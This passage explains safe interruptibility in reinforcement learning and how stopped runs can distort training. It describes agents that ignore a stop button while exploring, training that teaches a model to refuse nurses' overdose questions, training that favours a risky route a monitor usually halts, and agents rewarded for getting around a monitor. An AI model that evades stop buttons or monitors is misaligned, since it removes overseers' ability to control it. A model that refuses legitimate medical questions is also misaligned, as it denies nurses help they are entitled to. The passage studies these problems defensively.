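The Q-learning robot continues to go outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, so it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

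One condition is that the robot keeps trying every action, so it must sometimes ignore the stop button while it learns, which is awkward for a safety device. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a situation, or 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller constant in the numerator of the fraction would make the robot more obedient but slow its learning. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other. This rules out permanent damage, which stop buttons are often meant to prevent.

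*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, notes that policy gradient methods have the same weakness as Sarsa, though a modification sometimes fixes it. Developers commonly use policy gradient methods to train language models. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn from being stopped, but the distortion can appear if the developer later trains it on the interrupted runs.

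If the developer gives every stopped run a reward of zero, and the detector often stops good answers about overdoses, the model will learn during training to avoid the subject. Nurses will then get refusals even from products that don't use the detector.

Orseau and Armstrong point out that leaving out the stopped runs can also bias training. Suppose an agent can do a job by a risky route, which a monitor halts nine times out of ten, or by a careful one, which it never halts. The risky route succeeds whenever the monitor lets it finish, and the careful route succeeds 80% of the time. With the halted runs removed, the risky route has a 100% success rate in the data, so training would favour it over the careful route.

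The warehouse robot had done nothing wrong when it was stopped because of rain, but the developer does want an agent to learn from being stopped when it tries to delete a live database. People therefore need to review interrupted runs before training and separate the false stops from the correct ones. The developer could let wrongly halted runs finish in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and score the results. For correct stops, the developer should penalise the harmful action rather than the triggering of the alarm, because penalising the alarm would also reward an agent for finding a way around the monitor.
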